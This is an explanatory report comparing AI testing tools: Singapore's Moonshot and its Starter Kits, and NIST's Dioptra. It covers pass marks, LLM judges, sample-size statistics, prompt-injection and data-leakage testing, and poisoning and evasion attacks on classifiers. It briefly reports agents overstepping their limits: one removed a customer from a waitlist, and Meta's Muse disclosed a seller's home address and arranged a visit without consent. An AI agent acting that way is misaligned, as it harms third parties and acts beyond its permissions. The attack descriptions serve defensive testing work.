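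The documentation gives no reason for these cut-offs, and equal bands of 20 look like a convenient default. Nineteen toxic replies in 100 might be tolerable from a research model under deliberate provocation, but not from a homework helper for children. Each recipe can have its own scale, so an A on one test may not mean the same as an A on another. The Foundation tells users to decide what result is acceptable, and the Starter Kit likewise leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark before testing. A letter grade also can't show how serious the failures are. The Starter Kit warns that an application with 99% accuracy may still fail dangerously in the remaining 1% of cases.

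The judge's mistakes also affect the grade. If an application gives 2 bad replies out of 100, and the judge catches both but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, Moonshot will report about seven failures, five of them false. A lenient judge will instead pass replies that should fail. IMDA describes cases where an application scores very badly and the failed replies show that the judge was at fault, so it advises starting with a small test before scaling up. Testers should also read a sample of the passed replies to catch a lenient judge's errors.

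The number of prompts also matters. If an application passes all 10 prompts in a run, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 26%, on a standard 95% calculation. If it passes 100 out of 100, the upper limit falls to about 3%. Both runs would earn the top grade on any sensible scale, although the second is far better evidence. The guide recommends running a test several times and reporting a confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true average, but a single letter grade can't show that range.

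Developers can also tune an application to the test, because Moonshot's datasets are public and its AILuminate prompts come from MLCommons' demonstration set. A company could adjust its filters to block those exact prompts without making the application much safer against new ones. This matters little for a team that wants to find faults in its own application, but a customer who receives a page of A grades should ask whether the developers tuned the application to the test prompts.

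### The version for automatic testing

A chatbot that passes a test may fail it after a change to its instructions or underlying model. The Starter Kit recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes. Repeating them by hand in a web interface soon becomes tedious, so IMDA has released a separate version of Moonshot for CI/CD pipelines, the automated processes that many software teams use to build, check and release updates.

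This version comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the program and everything it needs to run. The team writes a configuration file that names the application and the tests. When a developer submits a change, the pipeline starts the package, runs the tests with a single command, and saves the results as a data file. The team can also schedule tests, which could catch changes a vendor makes to the model when the team hasn't updated anything. IMDA says the first batch of tests suits question-and-answer applications and covers the same four risks as the web version's Starter Kit cookbooks. The package also includes "red teaming agents", automated attackers that a team can adapt to its product.

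Compliance staff can use a separate program to answer the generative AI process checks from the AI Verify Testing Framework and combine their answers with Moonshot's results. The program then produces a summary report, much like the one AI Verify produces for predictive models.

Automatic testing needs a more carefully chosen pass mark than a one-off test. Suppose an application has a 5% chance of failing each of 100 prompts, and the team blocks any update that fails more than five. An update that changes nothing would exceed the limit about 38% of the time, because a language model's answers vary. Developers would soon learn to rerun the test until it passed. A team can reduce these false alarms by repeating each prompt several times, but every repeat adds cost and delays the release.

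### Latest release and promised benchmarks

The most recent version on record is 0.7.6. Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, dates the last code change to 3 February 2026. DepScope's *aiverify-moonshot* (2026), from a service that tracks software packages, also lists 0.7.6 as the current version on 5 February, after 25 releases. Both records stop that week, so a newer version may exist, but AI Verify Foundation did not announce one on its home page in November 2026. Version 0.7.6 was still labelled "beta" more than a year and a half after the launch. IMDA calls the version for automatic testing "generally available", which usually means a developer considers software ready for everyday use.

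In the January 2026 Starter Kit, IMDA promised five new benchmarks about Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It also recommended several benchmarks from other developers. The table compares the Starter Kit's claims with Moonshot's list of Starter Kit tests as it stood a month later.

| Benchmark | Status in the guide, January 2026 | In Moonshot's list, February 2026 |
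|---|---|---|
| Singapore facts | In development, due "by 2026" | No, only the older set of 276 questions |
| Singapore law | In development, due "by 2026" | No |
| Singapore undesirable content | In development, due "by 2026" | No, only the older set of 59 questions |
| ASEAN facts | In development, due in stages from 2026 | No |
| ASEAN undesirable content | In development, due in stages from 2026 | No |
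| AILuminate safety 1.0 | Available in Moonshot | Yes |
| CyberSecEval 4, prompt injection | Available in Moonshot | Version 3, with an upgrade planned |
| Microsoft's BIPIA | Available from Microsoft | "Coming soon" |

One month was too short to expect the five regional sets, and some may have been released since. In November, the Foundation advertised Moonshot on its home page as "now integrated with Starter Kit" but did not mention the sets there. The regional sets matter more than another general benchmark would, because a company can get general benchmarks such as AILuminate or CyberSecEval elsewhere. Until they are released, a firm that wants to test a chatbot's knowledge of Singapore law has to write its own questions. For undesirable content, IMDA suggests two existing sets, RabakBench and SGHateCheck.

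BIPIA tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the application will read. This is a serious risk for any product that retrieves documents. A tester who relied only on the guide's table might also assume that Moonshot already had the latest CyberSecEval prompts.

### Bias and AI agents

The Starter Kit covers five risks, but Moonshot's Starter Kit cookbooks cover only four, leaving out bias in decision making, such as when an application that screens job applicants favours one group. Moonshot's documentation most likely follows an earlier draft of the guide. The software includes some general bias tests, but IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for this risk because each use has its own definition of fairness.

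The guide instead says that the technical tests in AI Verify can also test LLM applications for bias. This seems to contradict IMDA's statement that AI Verify cannot test generative AI, but both can be right if the application's answers are simple decisions. A company could record whether its screening tool accepted or rejected each applicant, list those decisions in a table with the correct ones, and calculate each group's error rates as it would for a lending model. This method wouldn't work for a chatbot that gives women and men subtly different career advice.

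Moonshot has no documented tests for AI agents. In January 2026 IMDA listed agents as future work for the Starter Kit, and in October it published a separate guide to testing them. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the guide includes checks of which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

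Moonshot's standard tests work with pairs of prompts and responses, so they would miss most of this. A programmer could write a connector that gives an agent a task and returns its final message for scoring, but that message might not reveal a failure. According to Chee, an agent in Australia booked the right gym class after removing another customer from the waiting list. In a case like that, the final message might simply confirm the booking, so the tester would also need a log of the agent's actions and a metric to assess them. Inspect, the British toolkit, already runs agents through multi-step tasks in a sandbox, so for now it is the better choice for testing agents.

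## Singapore's written guides for testing applications and agents

IMDA publishes two voluntary guides, both called Starter Kits, on how to test AI products before release. One covers LLM applications and reached version 1.0 in January 2026. The other covers AI agents and came out in October 2026. Both describe methods, so a company can follow them with Project Moonshot, another toolkit or its own code.

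The guide for LLM applications began as a draft for public consultation, which ran until 25 June 2025 according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. More than 60 companies commented on the draft. IMDA also drew on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which specialist firms tested other companies' applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) records that participants in the pilot wanted accreditation for testing and industry standards on what to test and how. The Foundation called the draft an initial step towards meeting some of these requests.

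The procedure has three steps: identify the risks and set thresholds, run the tests, and assess the results.

### Choosing risks and setting a pass mark

IMDA suggests that a company start with how people will use the application. Its example is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. Inaccuracy is a serious risk because the chatbot could leave out a condition or invent one. Bias is also a serious risk because the chatbot could systematically recommend less care for some groups. Data leakage and hostile prompts matter less if only staff can use the chatbot, but a small test for them is still prudent.

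A company that wants a finer ranking can rate each risk by severity and likelihood. Severity rises if errors could affect someone's health or job prospects, or if the users include children. Likelihood rises if nobody checks the output, or if the company has retrained the model on its own data, which can weaken the model's original safeguards.

The company then sets a threshold for each risk, meaning the worst result it will accept. IMDA sets no universal pass mark because an invented fact does little damage in a poetry application but could injure a patient in a medical one.

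Some thresholds are "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. For content that breaks the law or topics such as self-harm, the company should keep fixing the application until it has no failures on the benchmark. Where no absolute limit exists, the company can compare the application with a person doing the same work, similar products, the underlying model, an earlier version, or the results of a quick trial. The quick trial is the weakest comparison because it mostly shows how well the application already performs, so the company still needs a reason to believe that this level is good enough.

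Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's Government Technology Agency built for government chatbots, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. IMDA argues that some unsafe responses are tolerable because most users are not attackers and it may be impossible for any application to resist every attack. However, a single response that misleads citizens or gives harmful specialist advice requires investigation whatever the total score, so much of the protection depends on someone reading the failures and sorting them by severity.

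Companies should set thresholds before testing, so that the results don't influence where they set them. They may relax a threshold later if they have evidence that this is safe, such as another safeguard that limits the harm, and they should document the change. This is sensible for a team managing its own product, but a customer who learns only that the product passed can't tell whether the threshold changed.

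### Good datasets, metrics and evaluators

IMDA says a good test dataset resembles what the application will receive in use. For example, an application that helps doctors with paperwork should be tested on realistic clinical notes rather than multiple-choice questions about medicine. The prompts should cover common and rare topics, easy and hard questions, and both harmless and malicious users. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases when the stakes are high. Experts in the subject should help write the prompts. A company with little real data can use a language model to generate more prompts from a small set of good ones.

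A good metric measures the quality that matters and suits the form of the answer. A metric that counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer treats "sofa" and "couch" as different. Metrics that compare meaning avoid this problem, but they cost more and their scores are harder to interpret.

The evaluator can be a simple rule when the test looks for a phone number in a reply, but detecting sarcasm may need an LLM judge or a person. IMDA mentions that LLM judges have biases, including a preference for longer answers. A model trained for one kind of judgement is more consistent than a general LLM judge but may do badly at other kinds. Human experts should always check a sample of the automatic verdicts, particularly in high-stakes uses.

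IMDA recommends red teaming alongside benchmarks. One useful measure is how many turns of conversation it takes to get an unsafe reply.

### Tests for the five risks

Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks its replies. Component testing examines the application's parts, such as the filters that screen messages or the system prompt, which contains its standing instructions. Component testing helps explain bad results and can find faults behind good ones, such as when an application answers correctly despite retrieving the wrong documents. A tester can run a part by itself, or remove it and see what changes.

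| Risk | Output tests | Component tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Accuracy within the application's subject; refusal of questions outside it | Document retrieval and how well answers follow the documents |
| Bias in decisions | Error rates across groups; effect of changing one personal detail | Model, system prompt, input filters |
| Undesirable content | Type of content and how easily users can elicit it; refusal of legitimate requests | Input and output filters, system prompt |
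| Data leakage | Type of data and how easily users can extract it; refusal of legitimate requests | System prompt, filters, document access, model |
| Adversarial prompts | Direct attacks; instructions hidden in documents or web pages | Input filters, system prompt |

**Hallucination and inaccuracy.** The tester writes questions with expected answers and compares them with the application's replies. Long replies often mix true and false statements, so IMDA recommends splitting them into single claims. Suppose a shop's chatbot makes five claims about returning headphones and gets only the deadline wrong. The reply's precision, the share of its claims that are accurate, is 4/5, or 80%. If the expected answer contains eight claims, including those four accurate ones, the reply's completeness is 4/8, or 50%. The shop may care more about precision, since a customer can ask for missing details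 but may act on a false deadline.

If there is no expected answer, the tester can check whether a source document supports each claim, which IMDA calls grounding. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the document is out of date. For summaries, the tester should also measure length, because a summary that copied its source word for word would get perfect scores for grounding and completeness.

Many applications search a set of documents and pass the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student can open the wrong chapter or misunderstand the right one. The component test checks for each problem separately.

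The application should also refuse questions that are outside its subject or that its documents can't answer. KnowOrNot, another tool from the Government Technology Agency, removes one piece of information at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer.

One way to test decisions for bias is to compare error rates between groups, as AI Verify's fairness test does, but this requires knowing the correct decision for every case. Perturbation testing often doesn't require this. For example, the tester changes only "female" to "male" in a CV and checks whether the application's recommendation changes. The main metric is the share of decisions that change. Testers should also vary indirect clues, such as a mention of National Service, which suggests that the candidate is a Singaporean man.

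The guide describes a test of a Taiwanese company's tool for scoring job interviews. Asenion, an AI assurance company, created artificial candidates who gave identical answers but differed in gender and race. It then applied the American four-fifths rule to their scores.

Random variation can look like bias in these tests. If an application gives a different recommendation for 5% of CVs when testers rerun them unchanged, the same rate after a change of gender is no evidence of bias. Running the unchanged CVs twice would provide a baseline. IMDA advises companies to fix unstable results before they assess fairness.

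**Undesirable content** is material that is socially harmful, illegal or against the company's policies. Each company has to write its own list, because laws and customs differ. An application in Thailand, for example, may need to avoid mocking the monarchy. The test prompts should range from openly malicious to harmless, because harmless questions sometimes produce bad replies too.

An application could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so IMDA also recommends testing whether it helps with legitimate requests. IMDA suggests XSTest, a public benchmark with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about making one's wife "explode with laughter".

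To test a filter, the team collects the harmful messages the filter missed and the harmless ones it blocked, then looks at their scores. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above 0.7. If a harmful message scored 0.6, a lower threshold would catch similar ones but also block more harmless messages. If it scored 0.05, the filter did not recognise it as harmful, and the team probably needs a second filter.

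To test for data leakage, testers should use most of their prompts to ask for specific information that the application can access, such as a named customer's phone number. They can also plant "canary phrases", invented markers that prove a leak if they appear in a reply. If the application agrees to provide an address but gives a wrong one, it has not leaked anything, but IMDA suggests recording that it agreed as a warning sign. Running the same prompts with and without the system prompt shows how much protection the system prompt provides.

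Vulcan, a security testing company, examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot and found that safeguards could work in English but fail in Chinese. Data leakage was a critical concern even though only employees used the chatbot. The medical example therefore seems to understate the risk by suggesting that leakage matters less because the chatbot is internal. Colleagues often have no right to see each other's records or every patient's history.

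An adversarial prompt combines an attack technique with a goal. A tester might first ask a bank's chatbot plainly for a customer's card number, then claim to be the branch manager and invent an emergency. Trying several techniques with the same goal shows which ones defeat the safeguards. The usual metric is the attack success rate, but testers can also measure how well the application does its normal job during an attack.

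To test for indirect prompt injection, the tester plants instructions in a document and asks a harmless question that makes the application read it. The application should treat the planted instructions as information and not obey them. IMDA says these tests can't replace wider cybersecurity testing.

The recommended benchmarks also need some adapting. For example, a company can't use CyberSecEval 4 unchanged to test a whole application, because the benchmark alters the system prompt. A model's good score under those conditions may not apply to the finished product.

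### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an application passes all 100 prompts in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, its chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. A perfect score on 100 prompts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts, the limit falls to about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this limit.

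| Prompts, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first four rows give IMDA's recommended minimum dataset sizes. They are probably enough to find common faults, but not to show that serious failures are rare. The public version of the AILuminate safety benchmark has 100 prompts for each type of harm, so an application could pass the hard gate for self-harm and still fail on up to 3% of similar prompts, or 300 in 10,000.

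Scores near a threshold are uncertain too. An application that gives 95 safe replies out of 100 meets a 95% threshold, but its true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The same score on the 1,600 prompts in Litmus would narrow the range to about 94% to 96%.

The guide deals with only part of this uncertainty. IMDA acknowledges that an application that passes a hard gate on known cases may still fail in unusual ones, but it doesn't calculate how often. The confidence interval it recommends measures how much the application's answers vary between runs of the same prompts, not how well it would do on new ones. Ten runs of 100 prompts produce 1,000 results but still test only 100 prompts. If every run is perfect, an interval calculated from the variation between runs has zero width, which suggests more certainty than the test can provide.

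A footnote in the guide also wrongly states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. A test of that size would miss such a rare failure about 37% of the time, and reaching the stated confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. The correct figure strengthens the footnote's broader point that brute-force testing for very rare failures may be impractical.

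These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use, which is often untrue of artificial datasets. In one of the guide's case studies, the testing company AIDX used a language model to turn 68 questions into 680 hostile prompts. If a chatbot passed 680 independent prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.4%, compared with about 4% for 68. Variations on the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so passing all 680 of these prompts would support a limit somewhere between the two.

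### The guide for AI agents

Computer Weekly reported that IMDA was already preparing guidelines for testing agents when it launched its governance framework for them in January 2026. The resulting Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability appeared on 14 October. IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

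The guide for agents has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026): identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The guide for LLM applications also recommends monitoring after release, but as part of its last step. A separate step is reasonable for agents because the websites and tools they use can change even if the developer changes nothing.

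The larger difference in testing agents is that testers examine what the agent did as well as the result. Chee reports that they look at the decisions the agent made along the way, any mistaken or unauthorised actions, and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA says this is because agents can access sensitive data and change their surroundings. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone reads its report.

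Chee adds that the guide uses case studies to show how companies can adapt the tests to different systems. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave examples of agents that had gone wrong in real use. One was Meta's Muse agent, which handled a sale on Facebook Marketplace in Canada. It gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

As with the gym booking, the final result alone might have looked like a success. Under the four steps, a tester could first list unapproved appointments and the disclosure of private information as risks. The test could use an invented seller, whose address the agent can see, and a scripted buyer who asks to collect the item. The tester would check the logs to see whether the agent shared the address and whether it asked the seller first. The developer would repeat the test after each update and watch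 for similar disclosures in real use.

This kind of testing finds more faults per run, but each run takes longer than asking a chatbot a single question because the tester has to build a realistic environment, reset it after every attempt and read long logs. If a team only has time for 20 independent runs and the agent passes them all, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised, which makes limits on its permissions more important.

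### Lasting guidance and comparable results

One argument for written guides is that they outlast software. If a vendor changes how programs connect to its model, a toolkit stops working until somebody updates it. But a company can use a written test, such as changing one detail in a CV and comparing the results, on any current or future model. Guidance can also cover a new problem sooner, as it did with bias in decisions, which the AI Verify Foundation's instructions for Moonshot leave out.

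Parts of the guidance age quickly too. IMDA tells readers to check for better benchmarks released after January 2026, and the AI models it names as possible judges already have successors. IMDA revised its governance framework for agents in May 2026, four months after launching it, to add case studies. The advice on choosing datasets and interpreting failures will probably last for years, but the lists of attacks and products will need regular updates.

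The more serious objection is that results are hard to compare when every company sets its own threshold. Suppose one bank's chatbot gets 95% on 200 easy prompts and another's gets 90% on 100 hard ones, with a different LLM judge. Both banks can say their chatbots met the baseline, but a customer can't tell which is safer. A universal pass mark wouldn't solve this, because the banks could still choose easy prompts or a lenient judge.

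IMDA accepts that this is a problem and lists comparing results and thresholds between applications as future work. It hopes that standard tests will eventually make public rankings of applications possible. Until then, one of its methods for setting a threshold, comparing an application with similar products, will often be impractical because the necessary scores don't exist.

The lack of comparable scores mainly hurts buyers. They need a common set of prompts and a common judge for each type of product, much as Litmus gives Singapore's government agencies the same prompts and default threshold. Companies could also publish the number of prompts, the judge, the original threshold and the failures. Publication is voluntary under the guide, but buyers can require it in their contracts.

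## Dioptra, the test platform of the US standards agency

Dioptra is a platform for running experiments on AI models and recording them so that other people can repeat and check them. Testers write their tests in Python, and Dioptra runs the code and stores it with the settings and results. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), where the agency works with private companies, built the software to study attacks on machine-learning models. NIST now presents Dioptra as a platform for assessing all the characteristics that the agency considers part of trustworthy AI, including fairness and privacy.

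### The attacks behind the design

NIST's *Motivation*, a page of Dioptra's documentation, sorts attacks on predictive models into three broad categories.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input so that the model gives a wrong output. This can mean altering a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice, or sticking a printed patch on a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads it.

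In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the model learns a false association. For example, someone could put a small yellow square on photographs of lorries, label the photographs "car", and add them to a public image collection. A model trained on that collection might mistake any lorry with a yellow square for a car.

In an oracle attack, which NIST also calls a privacy attack, the attacker tries to reverse-engineer the model, either to copy it or to learn about its training data. For example, an attacker might work out whether a particular patient's record was in a hospital model's training data.

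Developers can defend a model by changing how they train it or by cleaning its inputs, but a defence that stops one attack on one dataset may fail against other attacks or on other datasets. Testing every combination of two models, three attacks and four attack strengths takes 24 tests, and trying each with five defences on three datasets takes 360. NIST calls this growth a "combinatorial explosion", and designed Dioptra so that researchers could change one part of a test without changing the rest.

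The wider scope came later. In 2021, Booth and colleagues described a testbed with interchangeable datasets, models, attacks and defences, while the current documentation refers to "evaluations" instead of attacks and defences. NCCoE says that measurements of other characteristics are easy to add, which is true for a programmer who already has a test. Dioptra could compare a lending model's error rates between groups as readily as it runs an attack, for example, but a bank would have to choose the measure and write the calculation itself. AI Verify comes with both a decision tree and the calculations. NIST's main worked example for Dioptra is still attacks on predictive models.

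### From a Python function to a saved result

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes how Dioptra's parts fit together. A tester first writes a Python function for each step of a test. In a test of an image classifier, one function might load the photographs, another might alter them to fool the classifier, and a third might count the correct answers. The tester then registers each function as a "task" and specifies the types of data it takes in and returns. A set of code files containing registered tasks is called a "plugin".

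An "entrypoint" chains tasks into a workflow. The tester lists the steps in a short text file and notes which earlier outputs each step needs. The steps cannot form a loop, so Dioptra can always work out a valid order. If the scoring step needs the altered photographs, for instance, Dioptra finishes the attack first. An entrypoint also has parameters, which NIST's *Entrypoints* compares to knobs. The tester sets them at the start of each run, so the same entrypoint can test a weak attack and then a strong one without code changes.

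A "job" is one run of an entrypoint with particular settings, and an "experiment" contains a group of entrypoints and their jobs.

Each job waits in a queue until a "worker" picks it up. According to NIST's *Queues and Workers*, a worker is an environment with all the software the job needs. Several workers can share a queue and run jobs in parallel. The default workers have either TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two best-known packages for building neural networks, and come in versions for ordinary processors and for graphics processors (GPUs). All include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, so testers don't have to program the common attacks themselves. Users can also build workers with other packages.

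Finally, the job can save its outputs to disk as "artifacts", such as a trained model or a set of altered photographs. A later job can load an artifact, so a tester can train a classifier once and attack it many times.

### What makes a result repeatable

Before a job runs, Dioptra checks that each task in the chain will receive the type of data it expects. If a tester connects text to a task that expects a table, Dioptra flags the mismatch before anyone wastes hours of computing time. The check can't catch mistakes that leave the types intact, such as scoring a classifier on the photographs it was trained on instead of new ones.

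Dioptra also takes snapshots, which are saved versions of a plugin, entrypoint, experiment or artifact. If a tester runs an attack in March and finds a bug in the code in April, the March result is still linked to the March code, so a colleague can check whether the bug affected it. NIST's *Artifacts* explains that each saved file is also linked to the version of the plugin that can read it, so the file still loads after someone rewrites the plugin.

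The third safeguard is the history of each job. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* shows that users can look up a job's settings, input files, status, log messages and metrics, which are numerical results such as accuracy. A metric can also have a history, so users can see how accuracy changed during training.

Even with all this, a second laboratory may get a different result. Many attacks start from a random point, so the tester needs to include the random seed in the settings. The second laboratory also needs the same photographs and package versions. NIST's examples of things that have snapshots do not include workers, so testers should keep a copy of the worker they used.

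The record is not tamper-proof either. The same source code includes commands for deleting a job and for adding a metric to a job by hand. These are ordinary features, but they would let a company run 24 jobs, delete the four worst and show an auditor only the other 20. An auditor should ask for the full list of planned combinations, check that none is missing, and rerun a few.

### Two classifiers, three attacks, four strengths

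Suppose a company wants to test how well its two classifiers, which recognise objects in photographs, withstand three evasion attacks. Classifier A had ordinary training, while classifier B was also trained on attacked photographs, a common defence.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel once, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the best direction each time, so it usually increases the error more. The square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that increase the error. It needs only the classifier's output scores, while FGSM and PGD need access to its internal workings.

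The strength of an attack is the most it may change any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The company tries strengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16. With two classifiers and three attacks, that makes 24 jobs, all from one entrypoint whose parameters are the classifier, the attack and the strength. The tester can submit them through the web interface or with a short script. If each job takes 20 minutes, all 24 take eight hours with one worker or two hours with four.

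For each job, the company could look up the following:

| Part of the record | Example: PGD on classifier B at strength 8 |
|---|---|
| Settings | Attack: PGD; strength: 8; photographs: 1,000; random seed: 1 |
| Input artifact | The trained classifier B |
| Snapshots | The versions of the plugin, entrypoint and experiment |
| Status | Finished |
| Metric | Accuracy: 0.50 |
| Log | Messages from the code, such as a warning about a damaged file |
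| Output artifacts | The altered photographs and the classifier's answers, if the tester chose to save them |

The next table gives the accuracy from all 24 jobs. The figures are invented for illustration. Two more runs without an attack give baseline accuracies of 95% for classifier A and 88% for classifier B.

| Classifier and attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
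| A, FGSM | 55% | 40% | 28% | 18% |
| A, square attack | 50% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| A, PGD | 20% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| B, FGSM | 83% | 76% | 60% | 38% |
| B, square attack | 84% | 77% | 57% | 28% |
| B, PGD | 82% | 74% | 50% | 17% |

A single call to Dioptra fetches the metrics for every job in an experiment, according to NIST's *Experiments Client Methods*. The tester can then plot each row as a curve of accuracy against attack strength. A steep drop on the left means that tiny changes can fool the classifier. Under PGD, classifier A falls from 95% to 20% at the lowest strength, while classifier B falls only from 88% to 82%. The two curves cross somewhere between strengths 0 and 2, so A is the better choice only if nobody attacks it. Choosing B means giving up seven points of ordinary accuracy, which may be worthwhile for a security camera but probably isn't for a holiday photo album.

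These curves show how large a change the attacker needs, which AI Verify's robustness test does not report. They are still easy to misread.

Testing a classifier only with a weak attack overstates its robustness. At strength 4, classifier A keeps 40% accuracy under FGSM but only 3% under PGD. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, advises against relying only on weak attacks such as FGSM and recommends simulating an attacker who knows the defence and designs an attack to break it.

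Averaging across attacks is no better. Classifier A's average at strength 4 is about 20%, which means little because an attacker can choose PGD. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which ran 15 attacks and presented the results as curves, criticises an earlier testing platform, DeepSec, for averaging in this way and for testing defences with images designed to fool undefended models. A Dioptra user could easily make the second mistake by saving the photographs that fooled classifier A and loading them into a job for classifier B. The job would run because the types match, but B would probably score much better than it would against photographs designed to fool it.

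Even the lowest curve may overstate how well a classifier withstands attack. At strength 8, PGD leaves classifier B with 50% accuracy, but an attacker could try all three attacks on each photograph and might succeed with the square attack where PGD fails. Calculating accuracy against that attacker requires the classifier's answer to each photograph under each attack, so it is worth saving those answers as an artifact along with the overall score. With 1,000 photographs, an accuracy of 50% also has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so small gaps between curves mean little.

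The other categories of attack need different experiments. For poisoning, strength could be the share of the training data the attacker has changed, and every job would have to train a new classifier. For an oracle attack, a tester could record how often the attacker correctly guesses whether a photograph was in the training data. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because a model can classify every photograph correctly and still reveal what was in its training data.

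### Releases and the executive order

Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022) traces the attack categories to a 2019 NIST report that predates the software. The article covers a July 2022 meeting of a government advisory board, where NCCoE demonstrated the first version of Dioptra. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told the board that many metrics exist and that testers should consider how the ones they choose relate to their planned use of the model. NIST advised testers to write down their assumptions about threats, pick the relevant attacks, run the experiments, and choose metrics for the most important risks. It also suggested asking whether the product needed machine learning at all.

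President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required NIST to help with model testing, and NIST named Dioptra as its response to that requirement. Version 1.0.0 came out on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. SC Media reported that this version added a web interface, user logins and tracking of every element of an experiment. The 2022 pre-release therefore lacked this tracking, which helps make Dioptra's results repeatable.

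President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended the instruction, but NIST has since released version 1.1.0 of the software. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists its release date as 19 February 2026, almost 19 months after version 1.0.0. PyPI also lists 17 January 2026 for versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1, but they appeared one second apart and were most likely late uploads of older releases.

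Version 1.1.0 is easier to install because NIST now provides ready-made software containers, which users of 1.0.0 had to build themselves. Access controls, which would limit what each user can see or change, were "coming soon" in version 1.0.0 and still are in 1.1.0. Users have to log in, but NIST's *Dioptra Components* says there is currently only one group, called "public". A testing laboratory with two competing clients should probably install a separate copy for each.

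### Language models and remotely hosted models

Dioptra has no documented, ready-made tests for language models. NIST's sample experiments are for image and audio models, and the attack library in the default workers is mainly useful for classification models. A programmer could still use Dioptra to test a language model, because PyTorch can run models with published weights and a custom worker can include any other packages the test needs.

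Commercial models that run on the vendor's own computers are harder to test with Dioptra. When version 1.0.0 came out, BTW Media's *NIST re-releases Dioptra tool to combat AI security threats* said it worked only with locally hosted models, which excluded GPT-4, then one of the leading commercial models. The current version can probably be extended to test such models, because its tasks are ordinary Python functions. A programmer could write one that sends prompts to a vendor and collects the replies, provided the worker has internet access, but would also have to write the prompts and the scoring. Moonshot and Inspect already have connections to vendors' models, and both come with tests.

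A remote connection would not make every attack possible. FGSM and PGD calculate how each part of the input affects the model's error, which they cannot do if the vendor returns only text.

Testing a model that runs on a vendor's computers would weaken Dioptra's main advantage. Dioptra can save the prompts, code and replies, but not the model itself. If the vendor updates the model, the same job with the same settings may give a different result, and nobody can go back to the old version to find out why. Every toolkit has this problem with remote models, but it matters more for Dioptra because its main purpose is repeatable experiments.

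NIST's research on attacks has kept up with current AI systems better than Dioptra has. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft of its next catalogue of attacks, which focuses on attacks on AI agents. Dioptra's documentation still cites the 2025 edition and explains only attacks on predictive models. To test an agent in Dioptra, a programmer would have to build the agent's tools, its environment and the scoring of its actions. Inspect already provides much of this.

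### A laboratory bench with no verdicts

The most obvious objection to Dioptra is that it needs skilled people to run experiments on it. Most companies have nobody to do this and want an answer about their product.

NIST's beginner's tutorial, *Running Hello World*, supports this view. Printing one line of text takes five steps: write a Python function, put it in a plugin and register it, define an entrypoint, create an experiment and submit a job, and open the log. In a later lesson, *Saving Artifacts*, users have to paste in and register more code before Dioptra can save a list of numbers to a file. SC Media reported that the demonstrations can help people with little programming experience. That is probably true for running the demonstrations themselves, but a company still needs someone who knows both Python and the relevant attacks to create its own test.

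Experiments also typically need significant computing power, according to SC Media, which reported that NIST had officially tested version 1.0.0 on a server with four GPUs. Small experiments can run on an ordinary computer, but running 24 attacks on a large model there would take a long time. In 2022 NIST thought that consumers might eventually use Dioptra to check how a product had been assessed. This seems unrealistic unless somebody else prepares the experiment for them.

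The company ends up with 24 numbers but no pass mark. NIST grades models in a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the programme uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping the data exclusive makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Anyone who has the code, the model and the data can repeat a Dioptra test.

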